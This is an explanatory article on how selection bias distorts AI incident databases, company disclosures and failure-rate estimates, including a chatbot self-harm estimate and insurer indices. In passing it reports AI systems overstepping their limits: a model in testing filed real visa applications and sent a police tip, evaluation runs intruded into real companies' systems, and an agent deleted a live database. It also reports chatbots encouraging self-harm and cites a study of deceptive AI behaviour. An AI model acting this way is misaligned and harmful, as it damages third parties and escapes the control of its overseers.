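# Selection bias in voluntarily shared AI safety data, and how to correct for it

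## What is selection bias in shared safety data?

Selection bias is error that arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on what the analyst wants to measure. If companies are less willing to report their AI systems' serious failures than their small ones, anyone who relies on the reports will think serious failures are rarer than they are.

The problem matters for AI safety because regulators, insurers, researchers and buyers see little directly and rely mostly on what somebody chose to share. A developer, by contrast, has the transcripts of its own tests and many of its customers' conversations.

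Some of that material consists of incident reports, which describe particular failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public incident databases hold only what people have publicly reported or voluntarily submitted. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report when a model escapes its limits. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, though, the public learned of recent cases not only from AI firms but also from companies that AI agents had breached, government evaluators and independent researchers.

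Developers also publish evaluation results, which are scores or failure rates from tests they ran themselves. They choose both the tests and which results to publish. Opt-in logs are records of use that the user or organisation agreed to share. Whoever holds the logs then decides which ones to release.

### What a count contains

Three quantities determine how many reports of a failure an analyst should expect to find:

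*expected reports = exposure × true failure rate × reporting probability*

Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, such as miles, conversations or sessions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software). The true failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Reporting probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the data set, averaged over all failures that occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also separates these three quantities and points out that raw counts combine them.

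A count of reports alone cannot determine the exposure, the failure rate, and the share of failures reported. Suppose a million agent sessions produce 400 reports. Even with the exposure known, the count gives only the product of the failure rate and the reporting rate, 0.0004. That product is consistent with one failure in every 2,500 sessions and every failure reported, or with one failure in every 50 sessions and one in 50 failures reported. If the reports are genuine and contain no duplicates, the failure rate is at least one in 2,500, but the count doesn't set an upper limit.

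A developer can record many incidents just because it runs many tests. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs can produce that many incidents.

Trends are also hard to interpret because all three quantities can change at once. Mengesha and colleagues examine conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and count a failure when the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that failures rose 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The number of these conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to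 33%. Matching cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from news articles, tripled from two to six. Readers of the database could not have known from this increase that the failure rate had fallen.

That estimate is rough. It applies OpenAI's voluntarily published figures to every other chatbot, and once Mengesha and colleagues allow for uncertainty, their model gives a weight of only 59% to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell.

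The probability that a failure is reported can even move in the opposite direction from the failure rate. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) found that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while accidents became less frequent. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest raises news-based counts of failures, while growing familiarity lowers them by making each failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, which would mean that under-reporting, the share of failures that nobody reports, is getting worse.

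### The reporting funnel

The probability that a failure is reported depends on several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a failure must pass through to appear in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An incident from 2026 illustrates each stage. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there.

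**Detection.** Somebody has to be able to notice the failure, which in practice means looking for it. The model filed one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), so no cases were known for more than four months.

An earlier search shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the effort put into looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began only after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. The review found three intrusions into real organisations' systems. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. The review also missed a batch of transcripts, and SecurityWeek reported that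 Anthropic discovered a fourth intrusion, dating from January, when it found that batch in August. The known total rose from zero to four, although all four intrusions had happened before the review began.

**Attribution.** Someone must also recognise that an AI system was responsible. An official who opens an incomplete visa application has little reason to suspect a language model. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, with the name and contact fields left blank. The police had little reason to suspect a model either, because the link to it was in the developer's records.

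**Recording.** Those records must exist and survive. Anthropic had transcripts of the visa tests to go back to, but its record-keeping failed in another case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, in place until April 2026, that switched off both the safety filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms and the logging of flagged traffic. Anyone looking for a dangerous exchange afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

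**Disclosure.** The record then has to reach someone who will report it. Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on October 8 and published an account the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a category of cases in which Claude submitted "a sensitive form on a real website". It omits the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gives less detail than it otherwise would. A State Department official gave Axios the number of applications and their dates.

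**Capture.** A database has to pick up the report. This case was easy to find because it had a White House statement and national news coverage. How many entries it makes depends on the database's rules. The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, gives a campaign with many parts one record (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*), so 20 applications would probably make one entry.

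**Scope.** Finally, the event must fit the database's definition. The State Department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems, so the episode looks like a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm. The OECD's monitor, another news-based database, counts only events that led to harm as "incidents" and files plausible dangers separately as "hazards", so an analyst who downloaded only its incidents might miss this episode.

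Modest losses at each stage add up to a large loss overall because the pass rates multiply. For illustration, if 80% of the failures that reach each of the six stages pass it, 26% end up in the database. At 70% per stage, 12% do. Differences between kinds of failure also multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sudden, dramatic failures pass each stage 90% of the time and slow, quiet ones 60% of the time. About 53% of the dramatic failures and 5% of the quiet ones then end up in the database. If the two kinds are equally common in the world, the dramatic ones will outnumber the quiet ones in the data by about eleven to one.

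### Two firms

The same arithmetic can reverse a comparison between companies. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures that occur | 1,000 (1 per 1,000 sessions) | 5,000 (5 per 1,000 sessions) |
| Failures the firm detects | 800 (80%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Failures the firm reports | 400 (half of those detected) | 100 (a tenth of those detected) |
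| Reporting probability | 40% | 2% |

Firm B appears four times safer than Firm A, but its true failure rate is five times as high. Dividing reports by sessions doesn't correct this because the two firms have equal exposure. A still has 400 reports per million sessions, and B has 100. The ratio of reports equals the ratio of true failure rates multiplied by the ratio of reporting probabilities. For B relative to A, that is 5 × 1/20, or one quarter. A's better monitoring accounts for a factor of four in the twentyfold difference in reporting probability, and its greater openness accounts for a factor of five.

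Suppose B invests in monitoring and detects 80% of its failures instead of 20%. Its reported failures quadruple, from 100 to 400, although its agents behave exactly as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* encounters this problem in building an index of AI incidents for insurers, and lists investment in detection among the biases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures.

### Kinds of bias and kinds of missing data

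Reporting bias is selection bias that arises when the nature of a failure influences whether people who know about it report it. Firm B doesn't report nine in ten of the failures it detects, and this is reporting bias if, for example, its staff hold back the embarrassing ones. Survivorship bias is error from seeing only the systems, firms or results that remain after others were withdrawn. An analyst who averages the failure rates of the agents on sale in December misses any that their makers withdrew in the spring because they failed too often.

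Statisticians also classify missing data by the reason for its absence, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of absence has no connection with anything about the case. A disk fault that wipes a random tenth of a company's session logs leaves fewer sessions to study, but the failure rate among the remaining sessions is still a fair estimate.
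- **Missing at random:** the chance of absence depends only on characteristics that the analyst has on record. A database might miss more Portuguese-language failures than English-language ones, while within each language a severe failure is as likely to be missing as a mild one.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of absence depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst takes all recorded characteristics into account. A company that withholds a report because the failure was serious creates data of this kind.

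The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because data that fit it can still be badly skewed. An analyst can correct the skew if they know the true size of each group. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases over-represent large English-speaking AI companies because they rely on media coverage. If company size and language fully explained which incidents were recorded, an analyst could in principle adjust for them.

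They are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected users' public posts about AI systems behaving deceptively, describes its sample as probably skewed towards behaviour dramatic enough to make someone post. The cases also had to happen to people with the technical knowledge to recognise them and no duty of confidentiality. Because reporting depends partly on how dramatic the failure itself was, the data are missing not at random. The direction of the bias can also vary, since users may share the worst cases while companies withhold them. No test on the collected data alone can establish which kind of missingness is present, because that would require the missing values. Incident data has the further problem that nobody knows how many failures went unreported, whereas survey researchers know how many people declined to answer and companies with opt-in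 logs know how many users refused.

### Why more reports do not help

Collecting more data reduces random error but not selection bias. If firms A and B in the illustration each ran 100 times as many sessions, they would file about 40,000 and 10,000 reports. Chance variation in A's count would drop from about 5% to 0.5%, but B would still look four times safer, and the analyst would be more confident in that wrong conclusion.

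The Agent Incident Registry is a real example. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved harm to a real party, with a 95% interval of 20% to 29%. When they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%, far outside that interval. The interval accounts only for chance variation within the disclosed sample, not for who chose to publish. In the whole registry, 285 records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of these involved real harm. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the registry's overall share of harmful cases would fall from 38% to 27%, even though no agent had become safer.

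### Finding hazards and estimating rates

How much selection bias matters depends on how an analyst uses the data. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and it matters little how the case came to light. OpenAI disclosed a single break-out in July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to check its own transcripts, where it found intrusions. Kumar and colleagues also use their registry to show what can happen. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent. Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, including one in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Even if the 92 are unrepresentative, they show that a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would leave a whole class of failure untested.

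Selection can still hide a hazard when a kind of failure is rarely reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as examples. These harms build up slowly and seldom produce a single reportable event, so their absence from a database is poor evidence that they are rare.

Selection bias does the most damage when shared data are used to estimate how often failures happen or which system fails more. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a count that works well for detecting failures cannot rank systems unless the outcomes, exposure and operating conditions also match. In the registry, real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving agents that needed a person's approval to act and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous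 agents. These percentages don't reliably measure the danger of autonomy, because the approval-gated group contains only two records of failures or attacks in actual use, against 33 in the fully autonomous group, and the registry doesn't record how many agents of either type were running. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the percentages would look much the same if researchers had mostly published demonstrations against approval-gated agents and journalists had mostly covered accidents with fully autonomous ones.

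## Which AI failures reach the public incident databases?

The Agent Incident Registry covers only AI agents. Three larger public databases cover AI failures of every kind: the AI Incident Database (AIID); the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries; and AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". All three depend mainly on the press, so they usually record a failure only after it has been in the news.

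### How the databases collect entries

Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor started in 2018 and modeled on aviation's accident records. A research assistant gathered most of the early entries by searching Google and reading the relevant results from the first three pages. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* advises readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", because it holds only cases notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

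Anyone can now submit a link, and editors decide whether the event qualifies and merge reports of the same event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching for incidents.

Four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). The database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the most active submitters are current or former AIID editors. What these few people read, and in which languages, therefore strongly affects what the database contains.

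McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute records too. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that eight years later this has not happened in the way he hoped. Of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, only 48 had a report that editors had tagged as a response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer. Most of the other records contain only what outsiders could find out.

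AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It held 905 incidents in May 2024. Its definition of an incident requires an event that "becomes public", which excludes any failure that a company keeps secret.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software sorts news for the AIM. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to check whether any of them belong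 together.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,579 entries in late October 2026, more than ten times as many as the AIID, but its count includes hazards as well as failures. When Mengesha and colleagues counted earlier in the year, more than a third of the entries were hazards. The hazards from October 22 include a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses and a humanoid robot demonstration in which nobody was hurt.

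Duplicates inflate the total further. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. News coverage often lasts much longer, so if a death leads to a news story in March, a lawsuit in June and an article about the wider trend in December, the monitor could record three events.

The grouping step can also fail within the four days. On October 21, the monitor listed an incident in which AI systems had discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The stated reason was that sites had gone offline to install the fix. On October 22, the monitor listed the same discovery again as a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred.

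Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for US cases in which chatbots were involved in self-harm, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of entries had risen almost tenfold, while the number of cases had tripled.

### Which failures get in

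Mengesha and colleagues sort failures into three groups by their chance of reaching a public database. The groups are informed judgements based on the stages of the reporting funnel, not on measured inclusion rates.

| Chance of inclusion | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic, new and plainly due to AI, with identifiable English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard | A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates |
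| Moderate | Somebody notices and records it, but AI's role is hard to show or someone has a reason to keep it quiet | Algorithmic discrimination that emerges through a lawsuit |
| Low | Slow, subtle and spread over many people, often in poor or remote groups and unregulated fields | A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes |

When a US chatbot gives a shocking answer, the failure can easily reach a public incident database. The user sees the answer at once, knows that an AI wrote it and has a screenshot. The screenshot spreads on social media, the company apologises, and several newspapers cover the story.

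A credit-scoring model used in a country where few people speak English may do a lot of damage without appearing in a public incident database. Each applicant sees only their own refusal and can't tell that their neighbours were refused too. No applicant has the money to sue, and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern of refusals.

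Even when a widespread harm is recorded in a database, it's hard to decide how many entries it should have. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a partly algorithmic system led officials to wrongly accuse families of fraud. Many of their children went into foster care. Editors can record the scandal as one incident or record each family's experience separately. If they choose one entry, the scandal counts the same as a single offensive chatbot reply.

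Frequent failures are also likely to be underreported. A popular chatbot that invents facts in a tiny share of its answers can still mislead thousands of people, and volunteers won't submit every case. The AIID's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. Without a method like this, the share of cases recorded will tend to fall as a failure becomes more common.

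### Evidence of skew

The AIID's sources lean heavily towards the English-language press. In the May 2024 data that Agarwal and Nene analysed, *The Guardian* supplied the most reports (143), and the next seven outlets were all American or British. AIAAIC linked 47% of its incidents to the United States and 2.3% to India. Tesla, Facebook and Google headed the list of organisations whose systems had failed.

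These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look. American companies deploy a great deal of AI, and a company with a billion users would be expected to have more failures than one with a thousand. Without knowing how much each company's AI is used, nobody can say how much of the 47% is due to bias.

An episode from 2026 is more informative because only the amount of searching changed. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AIID editor Daniel Atherton describes noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election. He looked more closely at the local press, then worked backwards in time, collecting incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, and six of those 15 date from 2025.

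The cluster of political deepfakes from Kosovo among the new entries partly reflects what Atherton chose to research. He warns against reading it as a sudden problem in Kosovo, as an analyst who sorted the entries by country would. More plausibly, many other countries have incidents in their local news that no contributor has looked for. Atherton's search was also limited to failures that Kosovo's journalists had already covered.

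The databases skew towards large companies partly because of their size and partly because the AI developer is often unknown. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool that made the scam. Anyone can see the platform, but the scammer may be the only person who knows who made the voice-cloning program. Ranking companies by number of incidents will therefore overstate the role of platforms and understate that of toolmakers.

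*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which pools all three databases, found no child's own account among its 1,331 incidents involving children. Every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so a harm that a child never mentioned to an adult had little chance of inclusion.

Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics. They use the database to compare similar incidents and see when companies respond and when the public demands new laws. That kind of study can work with an unrepresentative collection, provided nobody takes its percentages as rates for AI as a whole. Checking one database against another doesn't remove the sampling bias. The AIID and the AIM probably share many sources, so a failure missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. This also makes it harder to estimate the number of unseen incidents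 from the overlap between the databases.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise, but the database can't be used to separate the effect of scrutiny from that of wider use or more dangerous systems.

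The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI news events remained stable. By October, the OECD reported on its incident monitor's website that the share had fallen.

This helps correct for general surges of interest in AI, which should raise both numbers. But AI news is a poor substitute for AI use. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' share prices, incidents would make up a smaller share of AI news even if just as many occurred. Comparisons between topics have a similar weakness. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks each one's share. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes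 lowers the share for privacy even if privacy failures are as common as before.

The press may also stop covering failures once they become routine. An AI Incident Database analysis of press reports found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then kept growing, while coverage of robot incidents fell sharply. The analysis interprets this as a sign that journalists had shifted their focus, but robots could also have been failing less. We can't tell which from the reports alone.

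### Dividing harm by exposure: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues found that chatbots handled self-harm conversations better in 2025. Their method estimates harm and exposure separately and uses incident databases only to set a minimum for harm. It starts with a question in a fixed form: how many risk events occur in a given period among certain subjects with an opportunity for harm? Here, the subjects are US users' conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support, the risk event is a failure by the chatbot, and the period is a calendar year.

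The analyst then looks for the best available evidence, preferring a direct count from an authoritative source, then an estimate that combines partial sources, and then expert judgement. If experts can't agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. No source counts these conversations directly, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several partial sources.

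The first step was to estimate the number of chatbot users in the United States. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the US. Its share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60% over the period. Using that share to scale up to all chatbots gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.

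In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate holds for all chatbots, about 51,000 US users a week had such conversations at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the months gives an exposure of roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm from exposure, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated from the results, which were partly presented as graphs, that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's percentage gives about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

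Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 43%, to 1.7/3 (about 0.57) of its earlier level. The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when exposure rises and harm per exposure falls, as here. They call it "escalating" when both rise, "concentrating" when exposure falls and harm per exposure rises, and "receding" when both fall.

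"Mitigating" doesn't mean that fewer people come to harm. On these estimates there were 1.6 million more bad conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

The verdict is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within those limits and classified each result. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The limits are rough judgements, so these percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply.

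### How much rests on one company

Errors in the number of users, or in the 0.15%, raise or lower estimated harm and exposure together, so they largely cancel out when the analyst divides harm by exposure. The result then depends mainly on the percentage of undesirable responses. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is in effect OpenAI's finding about its own models, applied to other companies' models.

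Other companies may not have improved. If OpenAI's products accounted for 65% of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 43% instead of 33%. Even if the others had failed every time, it would be 57%, slightly below the 60% assumed for 2024. So if the 2024 figure is right, the overall rate would still have fallen under quite extreme assumptions about other companies in 2025.

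That figure is less certain because the estimate starts in January 2024, before GPT-4o came out, and OpenAI published no results for older models. The tests also used difficult conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. If the real rate in 2024 was below a third and the 2025 estimate is correct, chatbots became more harmful per conversation.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be accurate even when levels are wrong, because a stable bias cancels out when years are compared. If difficult tests double the apparent failure rate in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. The same is true of incident counts if the database records the same share of failures each year.

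There are good reasons to doubt that the bias is stable. The AIM replaced its older sorting software with language models in November 2024, late in the first of the two years under comparison, and the OECD is still relabelling the earlier entries. Atherton's search changed how much of Kosovo's news the AIID captured. OpenAI may improve faster on the conversations it tests than on those it doesn't. Performance in very long conversations is a particular worry, since several of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages.

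An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use companion chatbots that play a character. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The estimate does not separate these users' conversations from everyone else's.

Despite these problems, the calculation is more useful than the raw count, because a critic can see which number to dispute. But it can't be done for every harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and targets seldom learn of the failed ones.

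### An incident index for insurers

Insurers would like a figure for AI comparable to road deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts one by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage, with both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures include banned accounts and reports of content to a child protection centre. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text and other output that models process, and business spending.

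By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. If changes in reporting alone explained that fall, the average chance of a failure entering the data would have dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level in two years.

The series have different biases. News-based incidents depend on what journalists find interesting, and lawsuits depend on what lawyers think they can win. Company disclosures grow when a company invests in detection, and they include harm that the company prevented, such as an account that Anthropic bans before it does any damage. The bias in company disclosures makes the fall look smaller than it was, while growing under-reporting in the AIID makes it look larger.

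The paper checked its result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose only when the AIID and the lawsuits were both left out, partly because the remaining company disclosures have hardly any data for 2023. The decline therefore doesn't depend on a single series, but this check can't detect a bias that several series share, such as journalists and lawyers both losing interest in routine failures.

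The size of the decline varies widely with the data. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Better detection at OpenAI may have hidden a larger improvement, while the 91% figure may mostly reflect a 25-fold growth in spending that the number of news stories didn't match. An insurer would set very different prices depending on which figure it used. Neither figure measures the cost of each failure, and the worst cases have become more serious, from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

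## Which organisations disclose their own failures, and why do others stay silent?

Companies rarely report their own AI failures, even in legal filings that must disclose risks. US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits and penalties. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared these filings with the public incident databases.

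### What companies tell investors

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and could link 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports (short notices of major events) for the 12 months after each incident. Companies identified the incident itself in four cases (1.3%) and a resulting lawsuit or investigation in three more. In 278 cases the filings contained only general language about the same technology or kind of harm, and in 22 they contained nothing relevant.

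The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check whether their searches had missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found none.

The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise, its self-driving car business. Harm to other people had no detectable effect on disclosure. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but with only seven disclosures in total, the study would probably have missed even a threefold difference.

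*Whose Risks Count?* checks whether companies had warned investors about that kind of harm at all, which is an easier test to pass. It compares 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model labels each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings, with one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

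The study then compares each incident with filings from the companies that provided or deployed the system, using those in force when the incident began and the next regular ones. An incident counts as disclosed if the later filing names its risk type or if the company reported the incident directly. Only 1,901 incidents had both earlier and later filings. In 950 of them, or half, the company named the risk type in neither filing. In 845 it named the risk type in both, in 99 only in the later filing, and in seven only in the earlier one. Companies directly reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure.

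Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include false outputs, unreliable behaviour and security flaws. They did so for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm that the company's filings already covered. Changes to Alphabet's search algorithm that month also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but its filings mentioned no such risk before or after.

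A likely reason is that an injured driver can sue, while no particular person can sue when the press is weakened. The study can't confirm this because it has data on what companies disclosed but not on what each incident cost them. It does rule out the simplest alternative, that social harms are missing by chance because companies disclose so few types of risk. When the researchers shuffled risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, companies appeared to have warned in advance about 29% of social harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

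Both studies inherit the biases of the incident databases, so they miss failures that never reached the press. They also leave out private companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no SEC-registered company, and OpenAI is involved in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The matching also includes vague warnings. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as a warning about Bing Chat inventing facts. In a sample of 94 incidents counted as disclosed, 43 matches rested on general sentences like this and five were wrong. The true share of incidents that companies described in advance is therefore well below half. Even if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents would remain undisclosed.

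The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies seem to have become more open. But a longer list of risks in a company's filing is poor evidence about how often its systems fail. Companies mostly began naming AI risks at the same time, after ChatGPT's release. Researchers found 972 cases of a company naming a type of risk for the first time, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company.

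Tesla had warned investors about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet, 41% for Meta, 17% for Apple (12 of 72) and 5% for Amazon (eight of 150). Tesla's figure is probably high because a fatal car crash brings in the police and regulators whether or not the manufacturer wants publicity. Companies that supplied the AI system had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for those that only used somebody else's system.

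### Why silence should give a company away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect much more disclosure than this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed the unravelling argument, which holds that if customers treat silence as bad news, every company except the worst gains by revealing what it knows. The argument assumes that companies can withhold information but can't lie, that disclosure is free, and that everyone knows the companies have the information.

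Suppose five developers have failure rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per 1,000 agent sessions (invented numbers). Buyers know these five rates but not which developer has which. If nobody discloses, buyers assume the average, 3, for everyone. The developers with rates of 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. The remaining three average 4, so the developer with a rate of 3 now has a reason to publish too. Buyers then assume 4.5 for the last two, so the developer with a rate of 4 publishes. Only the worst developer is left, and buyers can infer that its rate is 5 even though it hasn't published.

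Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing loses a developer as much business as an extra 1.2 failures per 1,000 sessions would. The developers with rates of 1 and 2 still publish. The other three average 4, so if the developer with a rate of 3 published, it would lower its apparent rate by only 1, which is not enough to make up for the lost business. It stays silent, and so do the two with higher rates.

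Ronald Dye found a different weakness in 1985. Outsiders learn little from a company's silence when they can't tell whether it has anything to report. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each rate from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has searched its logs. The other five don't know their own rates and have nothing to publish. Of the five that searched, those with rates of 1, 2 and 3 publish. The two with rates of 4 and 5 can stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from the five that never searched. The seven silent developers have an average rate of about 3.4, so a developer that knows its rate is 5 looks much better if it doesn't publish.

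| Failure rate that the developer knows it has | Disclosure is free and everyone has searched | Disclosure costs the equivalent of 1.2 failures | Only half the developers have searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 2 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
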